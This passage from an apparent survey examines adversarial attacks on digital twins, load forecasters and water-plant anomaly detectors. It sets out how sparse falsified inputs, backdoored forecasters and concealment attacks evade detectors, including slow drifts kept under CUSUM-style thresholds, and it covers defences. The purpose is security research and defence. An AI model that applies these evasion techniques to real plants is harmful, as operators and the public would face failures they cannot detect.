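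The paper proves that, for small changes, the damage equals the overall magnitude of the sensitivities times a concentration factor, which for one input is at least 1/√d. It attributes POD-DeepONet's relative resistance to low magnitude, since its average sensitivity is 0.0003 against 0.0008 for S-DeepONet. That average is misleading because about a hundred inputs with no effect pull it down. Multiplying by 102 gives a total of about 0.03 for POD-DeepONet, nearly all in one input, and about 0.08 for S-DeepONet, which over four inputs is 0.02 each. POD-DeepONet's one sensitive input therefore seems at least as influential as S-DeepONet's main ones. Better explanations for its resistance are that the attacker has no other sensitive input to combine with that one, and that a model restricted to 32 smooth patterns per field cannot produce every kind of wrong answer.

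### How much error would a perfect solver make?

A false input would mislead even a perfect model. If G is a perfect solver, the gap between the twin's prediction and the true state of the plant splits into two parts:

f(b′) − G(b) = [f(b′) − G(b′)] + [G(b′) − G(b)].

The term f(b′) − G(b′) is the fragility of the learned model, because it compares the model with the solver on the same false inputs. The term G(b′) − G(b) is the error caused by the false inputs themselves, which even a perfect solver would produce.

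The heat exchanger study doesn't separate the two, because it compared the model's prediction with its own earlier prediction and never ran the solver on the false inputs. This matters because the changes were few but not necessarily small. Each false value had to lie within one standard deviation of the training average, but it could be far from the true value. An inlet temperature of 323 kelvin could become 275.4, a drop of nearly 48 degrees, and an inlet speed of 5 metres per second could become 4.25.

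A perfect solver given that false speed would calculate a flow 15 percent too slow. Pressure loss in a channel is proportional to the speed raised to a power between 1 and 2, so the solver would also underestimate the loss by 15 to 28 percent. Much of the error from single-input attacks may therefore come from correct physics applied to a false number. The paper proves that a model that closely matches a sensitive system must be sensitive too, and presents this as an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. But a twin needs that sensitivity to respond to real changes in inlet speed.

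Readers can't subtract the solver's share from the published figures, partly because the units are unclear. Successful single-input attacks produced average pressure errors of 61 to 73 percent. If these were percentages of the actual pressure, the errors would be at least 60,000 pascals, about 15 times the entire range of pressures in the training data. The percentages probably refer to rescaled values, so readers can't infer much from them about how wrong a pressure display would be.

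S-DeepONet gives the best evidence of real fragility. About a fifth of the successful single-input attacks on it altered one of the 100 heat values, with an average error of 16 percent. With three inputs, half of the successful attacks altered only heat values, and the average error was 43 percent. Extra heat at three points out of 100 should not change the flow through the whole channel that much. The altered points clustered at the far end of the channel. S-DeepONet processes that end last and is unusually sensitive to it. The other architectures, trained on the same physics, lack this weakness.

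Sun (2025), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, argues that a model should count as robust if it stays close to the solver as the input changes. The choice of measure also affects which attacks a search finds. In tests on the Burgers equation, a standard simplified model of fluid flow, attacks that maximised the change in the model's output produced a gap of about 0.10 between model and solver. Attacks that maximised the gap itself reached 0.73 under the same limit. The heat exchanger search maximised the change in output, so it may have overstated the models' fragility in some cases and missed the inputs that caused their largest errors in others.

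Either error makes the prediction on the screen wrong. Retraining can reduce f(b′) − G(b′), but reducing G(b′) − G(b) requires trustworthy readings.

### The one detector tested

The study ran only one check, a z-score test that flagged model outputs more than three standard deviations from the average output in the clean tests. Every successful single-input attack passed this check in all four models. A correct prediction for a different but normal inlet speed would pass too, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. With three false inputs, the share of successful attacks that passed fell to between 0 and 28 percent. The share was zero for S-DeepONet, so the check would have caught all the three-input attacks behind that model's 94.5 percent success rate.

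The researchers argue that checks on the inputs would also fail, but they didn't run any. They cite the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination of readings is, given how the readings normally vary together. They calculate that each false value adds at most 1 to the squared distance, too little to notice among 102 inputs. That holds only if the inputs vary independently, and the heat values don't. Every heat profile in the data is half a sine wave, and only the height varies, so one altered point breaks the curve. Near the end of the channel, where the attacks on S-DeepONet clustered, the true values are below about 2,000 watts per square metre, while the lowest false value the search could use was 6,285. A program that compared the readings with the expected curve should easily catch this. The check would be harder in a real plant, where heat profiles would be less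 regular.

A false inlet speed leaves no such trace, since any speed in the normal range can occur with any temperature and heat profile. Detecting it requires a second flow meter or a physics-based check like the mass balance in *BALLAST*. So the attacks that best demonstrate a weakness in the learned model are easier to detect from the inputs, while the harder ones would also have misled a good solver.

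The paper proposes running several architectures side by side because attacks designed for one model succeeded on another only 2 to 36 percent of the time. Those numbers are weak support, since attacks designed for NOMAD succeeded only 9 percent of the time even when the researchers reapplied them to NOMAD itself, and 36 percent of the time on S-DeepONet. The models' predictions may well differ when an attack exploits a quirk of one architecture, but if the inlet speed is false, accurate models will all predict the same wrong flow.

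### Later work on defences

The heat exchanger study proposes defences but tests none. A month later, three of its five researchers published *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026), which, unlike the earlier study, compares the model with the solver on the same false input. They repeatedly attacked a DeepONet, ran the solver on the inputs that caused errors, and retrained the model on the correct answers. They also put a filter in front of the model that compresses 64 input values to 32 and expands them again, to remove changes that don't look like normal physics.

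| Training method | Error on clean inputs, % | Error under attack, % |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.27 | 12.15 |
| Random false inputs added | 3.97 | 4.53 |
| Filter only | 2.59 | 2.64 |
| Targeted retraining only | 1.69 | 1.74 |
| Targeted retraining and filter | 1.21 | 0.83 |

Every method had the same budget of 600 simulations, so the improvement didn't come from more data. But the test used only the one-dimensional Burgers equation, with one training run per method, and the same kind of search generated the attacks for both training and the final test. In the last row, the worst error is lower than the clean error. That should be impossible on the same cases, because the attacker was free to change nothing. Either the two figures come from different cases or the search failed to find the worst inputs.

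Defences for image classifiers often train a model to give the same answer when the input changes slightly, because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *StablePDENet* why this is wrong for a physical system that is sensitive to small input changes. Their method instead penalises a model when a small input change alters how much its predictions violate the governing equations. On several benchmark problems, the method was more accurate under attack than two comparison methods and remained competitive on clean inputs.

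Sun tested training on randomly altered inputs paired with the answers for the original inputs. This made later attacks nearly five times as damaging on the Burgers equation, but it helped on a porous-flow problem. Training on the solver's answers to attacked inputs worked better on both problems, and cut the damage to a third on the Burgers equation. This method takes a lot of computation because it needs repeated solver runs and the solver's sensitivities. It also somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary data in the porous-flow problem.

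All these results depend on which attacks researchers tried. In *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) instead calculate limits that a model's output provably cannot exceed for any input within a given range. For four small models with one or two main layers, the guaranteed output range was 1.4 to 7.5 times as wide as the range they found by sampling. The guarantees loosen exponentially as a network gets deeper, so Hsiang and colleagues did not certify the robustness of an eight-layer weather model with 572.5 million parameters. For that model, they certified only a maximum predicted temperature for one fixed input. Nobody has yet reported applying any of these defences to the heat exchanger models.

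### No one acted on the prediction

The heat exchanger experiment measured only the error in the model's predicted field. The simulations described steady flow, so they could not show whether the error would grow, fade or be corrected by a new reading over time. The experiment also had no operator to compare the predicted pressure with a gauge, no controller to change a pump speed or valve in response, and no second system that used the prediction as an input. The consequences of even the 63 percent error for a plant are therefore unknown. Many studies of sparse attacks on electricity load forecasts have the same limitation.

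## Power grids: from a falsified weather reading to a failed restoration

Researchers in electricity forecasting have traced the effects of false inputs further than the heat exchanger study did. They feed the resulting wrong forecast of demand, or "load", into a model of the generators or the network and check whether supply can still meet demand. All the grids are simulated, although some of the demand data comes from real grids.

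### From a temperature to a generator schedule

Large power stations can take hours to start, so grid operators have to plan ahead. A forecasting model predicts demand between an hour and a day ahead from past demand, weather data, the hour and the day of the week. Operators often get the weather data from an outside company over the internet, so an attacker can alter it in transit without breaking into the control room.

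The day before, a "unit commitment" program uses the forecast to decide which generators will run in each hour. The schedule must satisfy each generator's limits: its maximum output, minimum running time and ramp limit, which is how much its output can change from one hour to the next. On the day, "economic dispatch" divides the actual demand among the running generators. If those generators can't meet it, the operator disconnects some customers (load shedding).

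Running generators can correct most small forecast errors by producing slightly more or less, but they can't correct an error that changes which generators are running. Suppose two generators can each produce 100 megawatts and tomorrow's demand will be 105. If the forecast is 101, the operator still starts both generators and the error does no harm. If the forecast is 99, only 2 megawatts lower, the operator starts one generator and 5 megawatts of demand goes unmet. Real operators keep some reserve, which moves this threshold but doesn't remove it.

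### A few degrees in Switzerland

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, trained three neural networks on Swiss national demand and on weather forecasts for the main cities. The networks' average error was 1.5 to 1.7 percent, but it rose to between 9 and 13 percent when an attacker could alter each temperature by up to 4 degrees Fahrenheit. The attacker did this without knowing the networks' internals, by either training a copy on the same historical data or querying the real model.

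Falsifying temperature readings by at most 1 degree Fahrenheit (about 0.6 degrees Celsius) moved one network's forecast by over 500 megawatts at some hours, and changes of up to 5 degrees moved it by over 1,200. Swiss demand in the data was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts, so even the smaller shift was at least 5 percent of demand. A real change of 1 degree would hardly alter national demand that much, so most of the error probably came from the learned model's fragility.

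Chen, Tan and Zhang then scheduled seven simulated generators using the false forecasts and dispatched them to meet the real demand. Over ten weeks, when attacks lowered the forecast, one method led to load shedding on 27 percent of days and ramp-limit violations on 90 percent. The other led to load shedding on 31 percent of days and ramp-limit violations on 86 percent.

In one example, demand rose steeply in the fifth and sixth hours, but the false forecast showed a flatter rise. The scheduled generators had enough total capacity but could not increase their output fast enough. In another, the schedule left a 1,500-megawatt generator off, and midday demand exceeded the forecast by over 1,000 megawatts. The simulated operator kept a reserve of 3 percent of forecast demand, less than 300 megawatts on a normal day. Attacks that raised the forecast mostly wasted money, because the operator ran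 unneeded generators.

The published table has no matching figures for accurate forecasts, so readers can't tell how many of the ramp violations would have happened anyway. The dispatch model could also use only the generators scheduled the day before, whereas a real operator can revise the forecast during the day, start fast reserve plants or import power.

*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, a 2019 follow-up by Chen, Tan and colleagues, also accounted for the limits of individual power lines. It used standard test networks with 14 and 118 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. False forecasts were very likely to cause load shedding in the smaller network. In the larger one, attacks on a limited area threatened the whole system.

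A smaller forecast error can do more damage than a larger one. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, poisoned forecasting models so that they worked normally until a certain pattern appeared in the input. Their attack changed the forecasts less than an older method did but caused greater operating losses, because it concentrated on the hours that mattered most to the schedule. Two anomaly detectors did no better than chance at detecting it.

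### Restoring power after a blackout

A grid has especially little room for error while it recovers from a blackout. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulates a recovery on a modified IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard model of a local distribution network. Faults split the feeder into four microgrids, small networks that can run on their own. Power comes from 26 sources that connect through inverters, as solar panels and batteries do.

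Each microgrid has one "grid-forming" source, which sets the voltage and frequency and adjusts its output to match demand. The restoration plan fixes the output of the other sources in advance. If the forecast is wrong, only the grid-forming source can make up the difference.

Two neural networks forecast demand from the previous 72 hours of demand and weather. The simulated attacker starts by finding the weather values that most affect the forecast and changing only those, within a set limit. Changing ten values raised the forecast error 2.4 times as much as a standard attack did in one network and 3.4 times as much in the other. Changing 100 values instead of ten only about doubled the increase, so a few readings account for much of the effect. Forecast error rose more for restaurants, hotels and other commercial buildings than for homes.

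A planning program then uses the false forecasts for seven of the buses. It decides, in up to four stages, which switches to close and which customers to reconnect, giving priority to some.

The plan also has to allow for a surge in demand when power returns, because heaters, fridges and air conditioners all start at once. Chao and colleagues model the surge as

P(t) = P₀(1 + a·e^(−t/τ)),

where P₀ is normal demand, t is the time since reconnection, a is the size of the surge and τ is how long it takes to fade. For homes in the morning, a is 1.33 and τ is 11.5 minutes. Demand therefore starts at 2.33 times its normal level and is still about 1.5 times normal after 11.5 minutes. If the forecast of normal demand is 10 kilowatts too low, a planner who applies this formula will underestimate the initial surge by about 23 kilowatts.

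Finally, a second program tests whether each stage of the plan can supply every reconnected customer at the true demand, within the limits on lines, voltages and sources. In the first stage, the grid-forming source only has to stay below its maximum output. From the second stage on, a ramp limit also applies, because a sudden jump in output could disturb the frequency.

Microgrid 4 shows the effect of the extra limit. In the first stage, true demand was 669 kilowatts instead of the forecast 648, and the grid-forming source supplied the extra 21. In the second stage, true demand was 2,844 kilowatts instead of 2,822. The source could produce only 21 of the 22 extra kilowatts, so the stage failed.

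Chao and colleagues attribute the failure to the ramp limit. The source's total output was lower in the second stage than in the first, so the limit must have applied to individual phases, the three circuits that carry the power. Individual phases may therefore have had imbalances larger than the total shortage of 1 kilowatt.

| Microgrid | First stage to fail | Fewest weather values changed to cause failure | Demand left unrestored, % | Restoration impact index |
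|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None found | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 21.6 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 81.0 | 0.203 |

The restoration impact index in the last column is the unrestored share of demand divided by the smallest number of changed values that causes a failure. For microgrid 4, it is 0.81 / 4, or about 0.2. A high index means that a few false values leave many customers without power. The 81 percent seems to include all the demand the plan would have reconnected from the failed stage onwards, so a small shortage can produce a large figure.

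The index works better for comparing microgrids than for comparing attacks. The standard attack changed 72 values and left 86 percent of microgrid 4's demand unrestored, slightly more than the sparse attack did. But the standard attack's index was 17 times lower, mainly because Chao and colleagues divided by all 72 values without finding out how few would have been enough. The index also doesn't account for how much the attacker changes each value. Chao and colleagues warn that critical loads may stay without power, but they count all demand equally in the unrestored share and give no separate figure for critical customers.

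### What a real operator could still correct

Forecast errors of less than 1 percent were enough to make the plan fail. The second-stage forecast for microgrid 4 was 0.8 percent too low, and the errors in the failed stages of microgrids 2 and 3 were 0.3 and 0.4 percent. Even without an attack, the Swiss forecasts were off by twice the largest of these errors, and demand is usually harder to predict for a neighbourhood than for a country. An ordinary forecast error could therefore make the same plan fail. Chao and colleagues don't test this because they assume the forecast is otherwise accurate. Their result is better evidence that the plan has too little margin than that the attack is unusually powerful.

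The simulation also does not let the operator react. After the first stage in microgrid 4, meters would have shown demand 3 percent above the forecast. The operator could have used that measurement to correct the forecast before starting the second stage, and Chao and colleagues cite earlier work on transmission grids that takes a similar approach. The operator could also have reconnected fewer customers at once or changed the output of the other sources. These steps might have delayed the restoration instead of letting it fail. Reading the plan beforehand would have helped less, because the true and false forecasts produced the same switching order.

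The attacker must be able to alter the weather data and, without inside knowledge of the model, to query it. Chen, Tan and Zhang point out that some companies sell forecasting as a service, which could make such queries possible. Chao and colleagues' model uses 288 values, four weather measurements for each of 72 hours. Their method queries the model twice per value, so a single round of estimates takes 576 queries, which a provider could notice. Providers are also targets. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) mentions a 2018 cyberattack on a major US load-forecasting provider but doesn't report any falsified forecasts.

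### Learned controllers under attack

In the studies so far, a neural network forecasts demand and conventional software makes the decisions. Researchers are also training neural networks to operate grid equipment directly. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the French transmission operator RTE hopes to use machine learning to run its grid autonomously.

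Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, attacked a learned controller that adjusts voltage equipment every hour on a simulated network. With accurate readings, the network had 650 voltage violations over about 1,200 steps. Falsified voltage readings raised the number to 3,000 with a simple attack and 5,437 with a stronger one.

The attacker in this test knew everything about the controller and could shift each reading by up to 10 percent of the normal voltage. Grids commonly allow a variation of 5 percent, so a normal voltage could appear far outside the limits, and any controller that relied on such readings would respond wrongly. Chung and Zhang report that a controller trained on falsified readings kept the voltage stable under attack.

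Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, propose ways to measure such failures in a controller that relieves overloaded lines. The measures include how often the controller's advice changes, how long the grid survives and how quickly performance recovers. Their simulated attackers can alter readings by up to 10 percent, a limit they chose because earlier work found that state estimation can miss changes of that size. In the intended use, a human dispatcher can reject the controller's advice, but the simulation used to train one of the attackers carries out the controller's choice directly.

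Other work tests controllers against a simulated "opponent" that typically disconnects power lines rather than falsifying data. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, found that controllers still struggle against such opponents and that the test grids remain far from realistic. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), training against an opponent lowered the controllers' scores during training but made them more consistent from run to run.

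### Defences and their costs

An operator can start by choosing a forecasting model that is less sensitive to corrupted data. *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks* (2017) compared four types of model after corrupting the demand history with random multipliers. Support vector regression was the most robust, closely followed by ordinary linear regression, and both did better than a neural network. But random corruption is a milder test than a deliberate attack.

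Adversarial training adds falsified examples to the training data. *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) introduced it to load forecasting, with the aim of balancing accuracy under attack against accuracy on clean data. In *Robust Load Forecasting towards Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Learning*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2022) used Bayesian training, which learns a range of plausible models instead of a single one. They report that this method was more robust than four earlier methods and just as accurate without an attack.

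The main drawback of adversarial training is the computing time it takes. In *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, Xu and Teng (2023) trained a neural network with only about 70 neurons on 32,000 examples. Finding the worst attack on every example took half an hour per pass through the data, or about 75 hours for 150 passes, before they ran the calculations in parallel.

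Xu and Teng's attacker blocks weather readings instead of changing them, and the operator fills the gaps with average values. Blocking did more damage than falsifying values within the limits they tested when the aim was to lower the forecast, which is the more dangerous direction. Encrypting or authenticating the weather data would not stop this attack, because the attacker forges nothing. Adversarial training made the model significantly more robust to it.

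Software can also detect and repair false inputs. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, tested this on electricity consumption readings. Their best detector scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if a detector catches every attack and raises no false alarms. A commercial forecasting model's built-in detector never scored above 0.32. In a separate comparison, the new detector wrongly rejected 2.2 percent of clean inputs.

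The repair software compares a rejected input with similar readings from the same customer's past and smooths out suspicious changes. Under normal conditions, it removed 62 percent of the distortion and made the forecast worse in 2.1 percent of repairs. During rare events, it removed only 29 percent of the distortion, made the forecast worse in 9.7 percent of repairs, and attempted to repair only 55 percent of the rejected inputs. Recovery from a blackout is a rare event, so the method may be weakest when a restoration plan depends on it. Detection and repair together took 8 milliseconds on average, so speed is not the main obstacle.

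Shi and colleagues' method does not check weather data, and none of these studies tests the defence of comparing several independent weather sources. How well this defence works probably depends on which weather data the forecasting model uses. A utility could use its own thermometers to check the past 72 hours of weather used by Chao and colleagues' model, but not the next-day forecasts used by the Swiss models. Independent forecasts often differ by a degree or more, so comparing them might catch a change of 5 degrees but miss a change of 1.

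Energy storage can absorb the effects of a false forecast even if nobody detects it. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) simulated the Texas grid with 2012 data. Altering the forecasting model's inputs by up to 5 percent raised generation costs over three months by 17 percent without storage, but only slightly with it. However, the simulated battery had a stated capacity of 16,000 megawatts, on a grid with a peak demand of about 80,000 megawatts, and the calculation leaves out the battery's price.

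A battery also helps less if the forecast errors are all in the same direction. The model treats the battery's capacity as stored energy, which comes to 16,000 megawatt-hours in hourly steps. A forecast that was 4,000 megawatts too low (5 percent of peak demand) would empty a full battery in four hours. Li and colleagues found that storage was most useful when overestimates and underestimates alternated, so an attacker would have good reason to avoid that pattern.

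A restoration plan may need a much smaller buffer, since the forecast errors in the failed stages were 6 to 22 kilowatts. Chao and colleagues suggest having the fixed-output sources supply more of the power in the early stages, so the grid-forming source keeps some capacity free for later. They have not tested how much this would help.

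## Water treatment plants: detecting falsified sensor readings

Much of the research on detecting falsified sensor readings in water treatment uses data from a small plant in Singapore that its owners built for people to attack. Researchers who study attacks on power grids work mostly with simulations instead, because they aren't allowed to cause real blackouts.

### A plant built for attacks

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a testbed belonging to iTrust, a security research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It produces 5 gallons (19 litres) of filtered water a minute in six stages, including chemical dosing, fine filtration and reverse osmosis. Each stage has its own controller.

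*A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known recording, made in December 2015. The plant ran continuously for 11 days, seven normally and four under attack. A server stored the values of 51 sensors, pumps, valves and other devices every second.

The team launched 36 attacks, which lasted from a few minutes to an hour. Twenty-six targeted a single device, and only six involved more than one stage. In one attack, the team switched off the pump that empties the first tank and held the reported level at 700 millimetres for 12 minutes to make the tank overflow. The readings took nearly two hours to settle afterwards. In another, they raised the reported level of a later tank to 1,100 millimetres for seven minutes. The controller responded to the apparent surplus by running a pump, and the real level fell below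 its low mark. None of the grid studies could show a false reading causing a physical change like this.

iTrust also built WADI, a small copy of a water distribution network. Its experimenters injected random false data into the tank level sensors, which ordinary checks could probably detect, as Albustami and Taha point out in *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025).

Researchers depend on these testbeds because plant owners rarely share their data. iTrust shares its recordings for free. According to iTrust's *Datasets*, it also holds exercises in which some participants attack SWaT live while others test their detectors. iTrust (2022) reported that by early 2022 it had a digital twin of all six SWaT stages ready for such an exercise.

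Many papers use the 2015 recording, so its flaws affect the whole field. Sources disagree on how many attacks it contains, with Goh and colleagues counting 36 and iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* listing 41. *BALLAST* cites recent criticism that dropouts in the recorded data can make detectors look more accurate than they are.

### Checking a tank against its pumps

A twin can detect an attack by predicting each reading and checking the residual. The prediction may come from a neural network trained on normal operation. One such network found 31 of SWaT's 36 attacks, according to Kampourakis and colleagues. It may also come from a physical law, as in the mass balance that *BALLAST* uses for the first tank:

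r = |dV/dt − inflow + outflow|

Here V is the volume of water calculated from the level sensor's reading, and dV/dt is its rate of change. The software estimates the flows from the valve and pump commands, using nominal rates of 2.5 cubic metres per hour in and 1.8 out. It treats values of r above 0.35 as suspicious.

If the inlet valve stayed open during the recorded overflow attack, water flowed in at 2.5 cubic metres an hour and, with the pump off, none flowed out. The tank would gain half a cubic metre in 12 minutes, which would raise the real level from 700 to 1,100 millimetres if the tank's floor area is 1.25 square metres. The reported level stayed at 700, so dV/dt would appear to be zero and r would be 2.5, about seven times the threshold.

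An attacker could do better by making the false level drift away from the true one slowly enough to keep r at 0.34. The gap would then grow by 27 centimetres an hour without triggering an alarm, and the plant's alarm limits for this tank are only 30 centimetres apart.

A common remedy is to add up small discrepancies over time. The CUSUM detector, short for "cumulative sum", keeps a running total

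c = max(0, previous c + r − b),

where b is an allowance for ordinary error, and raises an alarm when c passes a threshold. With b at 0.1, a steady residual of 0.34 adds 0.24 at every reading and soon triggers the alarm. The attacker now has to keep r at about 0.1, which slows the drift to 8 centimetres an hour but doesn't stop it. In Albustami and Taha's simulations, CUSUM left an attacker less room than a chi-squared test, which combines all the residuals at one moment into a single number. A large error in one sensor can get lost in that number.

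Lower thresholds catch more attacks but cause more false alarms. *Digital Twin-Driven Intrusion Detection for Industrial SCADA* (2025) reports that, in a simulated plant, a detector that used only physical residuals had a false-alarm rate of 7.8 percent. Combining learned checks of the residuals and the network traffic cut the rate to 2.4 percent. However, the software compares the twin with the sensors a hundred times a second and resets the twin to the sensor value if they differ by more than a tolerance. A sudden false offset would therefore produce a large residual only for an instant, before the twin took on the false value too.

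### Making an attack look normal

In a concealment attack, someone already manipulating the plant also alters the sensor readings so that a detector classifies them as normal. Stuxnet used a simple version, replaying a 21-second loop of old sensor values. *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba, 2023) brings together three sets of experiments on more flexible attacks.

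The first study, from 2020, limited which sensors the attacker could alter, and compared replayed readings with readings that a trained model had generated to look normal. The second, from 2022, used attacks that were not tailored to any one detector. Each attack broke an expected pattern in the data to test whether detectors actually checked that pattern. In the third, from 2023, the attacker knew the detector's internals and looked for the smallest change that would evade it. Erba also tested a countermeasure that combines several detectors. The work predates many current detectors, but later researchers kept its practice of specifying what the attacker can and cannot do.

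Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, in *FEVA-ICS*, a June 2026 benchmark from CISPA, KIT and Fraunhofer, tested 14 learned detectors. Ten used SWaT data. The other four used BATADAL, a simulated water distribution network from a detection competition. (Of the seven algorithms in that competition, Albustami and Taha note, the only one built on a physical model did best.)

The benchmark's attacker can alter sensor readings but not commands to pumps and valves. The attacker doesn't know how the detector works and can only submit data and see whether the detector raises an alarm. Every false value must stay within the sensor's valid range, and the falsification must not change abruptly from one second to the next. Sensors that normally rise and fall together must also do so in the false data.

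The main attack shifts one sensor's readings by a constant amount over a stretch of time, such as two minutes. It shifts correlated sensors the same way and anti-correlated ones the opposite way. It repeats this for each sensor in turn and keeps the version that causes the most misclassifications. The table shows six of the detectors.

| Detector | Data | Accuracy before attack, % | Accuracy under attack, % | Attack readings still flagged, % |
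|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | SWaT | 99.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | SWaT | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network with smoothed inputs | SWaT | 97.8 | 67.4 | 98.5 |
| Support vector machine | SWaT | 96.0 | 12.1 | 100 |
| Naive Bayes | SWaT | 84.4 | 50.2 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours | BATADAL | 78.0 | 3.8 | 37.1 |

Nine of the 14 detectors fell below 4 percent accuracy. Software that never raised an alarm would be right about 88 percent of the time, because that share of the SWaT readings is normal. Accuracy can fall so low because the benchmark also gives the attacker credit for making normal readings trigger alarms, which could exhaust the operators.

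The last column matters more for an attacker who only wants to hide. Ten of the 14 detectors flagged almost none of the attack readings. Ghosh and colleagues name the support vector machine as one of two detectors that kept some robustness, but it caught every attack only because it flagged every reading. Its 12.1 percent accuracy is the share of SWaT readings that come from attacks. The network with smoothed inputs performed better, although 73 percent of its alarms were false.

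Adversarial training raised a decision tree's accuracy under attack from 0.2 to 26 percent on BATADAL, but the naive Bayes detector's accuracy fell from 50 percent to zero. In the four pairs of detectors that the team tried, attacks designed for one detector also worked on the other in 12 to 96 percent of cases. Attacks transferred poorly when one detector analysed sequences and the other analysed single moments, which is a reason to run both kinds.

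Ghosh and colleagues enforce physical plausibility using correlations in the data rather than a model of the plant, so their attacks can fit the correlations but violate the mass balance. For example, if inflow and level usually rise together, the attack adds a constant to both readings. But a higher inflow should make the level rise faster, and adding a constant only makes the level look higher. A mass-balance check like the one in *BALLAST* might catch many of these attacks, but the benchmark didn't include one.

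### False readings that obey conservation of mass

An attacker can invent readings that satisfy the law of conservation of mass, even though the law has no quirks to exploit as a neural network does. In the overflow example, the attacker could report a closed inlet valve and zero inflow along with the constant level, which would keep r at zero while the tank fills.

*BALLAST* excludes this case on the grounds that the attacker would have to break into several places at once. The sensors may also report to different controllers, as in the simplified model of SWaT in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), where each tank has its own controller.

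SWaT's device list shows that having separate controllers doesn't always protect against falsified readings. The first tank's inlet valve, flow meter, level sensor and outlet pump all belong to stage one, so a single controller handles every device used in the tank's water balance. The tank in stage three is better protected, because the valve that feeds it belongs to stage two. But Goh and colleagues altered packets on the network that links all six controllers to the supervisory computer. If a twin gets its data from that network, an attacker with enough control of the network could falsify data from both stages without breaking into either controller.

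Albustami and Taha tested how much an attacker needs to know, using two standard simulated distribution networks. At a pipe junction, inflow must equal outflow plus local demand. Suppose 100 litres a second arrive, 60 flow on and customers at the junction use 40. An attacker who reports an inflow of 105 and a demand of 45 keeps the balance by changing two readings, and nothing further down the network looks wrong. Two or three sensors were enough for this kind of attack at several places in both networks.

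Their attacks also had to satisfy the relation between flow and pressure, but only near the altered sensors. In the smaller network, the false readings violated the mass balance by less than a ten-millionth of a gallon per minute. When the simulated attacker ignored the hydraulics, the violation reached 400 gallons per minute. In the larger network, changing readings at one pump and the neighbouring junction by at most 5 percent raised the day's pumping costs by 63 percent. This increase may not apply to a real utility, because the simulated pumps could run at unrealistically low speeds.

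To escape statistical detection, the attacker must also know the detector's settings for the altered sensors and how the operator estimates the network's state. Even with this knowledge, the search found no undetectable change for about four hours of one attack, probably because the pump was off and any reported flow would have looked anomalous.

These results show that an attacker doesn't need to understand the whole network. They don't test the argument about separate controllers, because the simulation assumes the attacker has access to the chosen sensors and doesn't model which controller each one reports to. A utility can make that access harder by sending a tank's level and flow readings through different controllers and over different networks.

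### A secret signal in the controls

Physical watermarking is designed to expose replayed sensor readings. The control software adds small, secret, random changes to its commands, for example by running a pump slightly faster or slower than planned. Genuine readings reflect these changes, while replayed ones reflect an earlier pattern of changes or none.

The secret changes can be smaller than the sensor noise. Suppose each one raises or lowers a flow by 0.02 cubic metres an hour, and the meter has random errors of about 0.1. One reading is too noisy to reveal the change, so the software combines many. It multiplies each residual by +1 if the change was upward and −1 if it was downward, then averages the results. Over 400 readings, the random error in the average shrinks to about 0.1/√400 = 0.005. Genuine readings give an average near 0.02 and replayed ones near zero, so at one reading a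 second the software can tell them apart in under seven minutes.

This method might have exposed the replayed pressure readings at Natanz if the comparison software had run outside the controllers that Stuxnet had taken over. It is weaker against an attacker who can see the outgoing commands and calculate how the plant should respond. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) note in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* that the method also needs something to adjust, so it can't protect a pedestrian counter.

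### Working out the true state

Resilient state estimation aims to recover the correct state without first identifying the false readings. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues say this usually requires that the attacker control fewer than half of the measurement channels. For example, if five meters on one tank read 5, 5, 5, 7 and 7 metres and the attacker controls at most two of them, the level is 5. If the attacker controls three, the majority can be wrong.

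The "fewer than half" rule is a best case. Suppose there are m exact meters and the attacker has falsified at most q of them. Recovery fails if two different states could each match all but q of the readings. Two such states would give the same values on at least m − 2q meters. So the estimator can always find the true state if every set of m − 2q meters is enough to determine it. When every meter measures the same level, one is enough, and the condition becomes q < m/2. With noisy meters, the estimate is approximate.

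Plants seldom have that much duplication. SWaT has only one level sensor per tank, and the flow meters show how the level changes but not where it started. An attacker who falsifies that sensor's reading changes only one of 51 values, far fewer than half, yet the true level can't be determined from the others.

As an extension, *BALLAST* suggests calculating the tank's current level from a known earlier level and the total flow in and out since then. But errors in the flow meters accumulate. In the example tank, a 1 percent error in the inflow would shift the calculated level by 2 centimetres an hour, or nearly half a metre a day.

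### When the twin falls behind the plant

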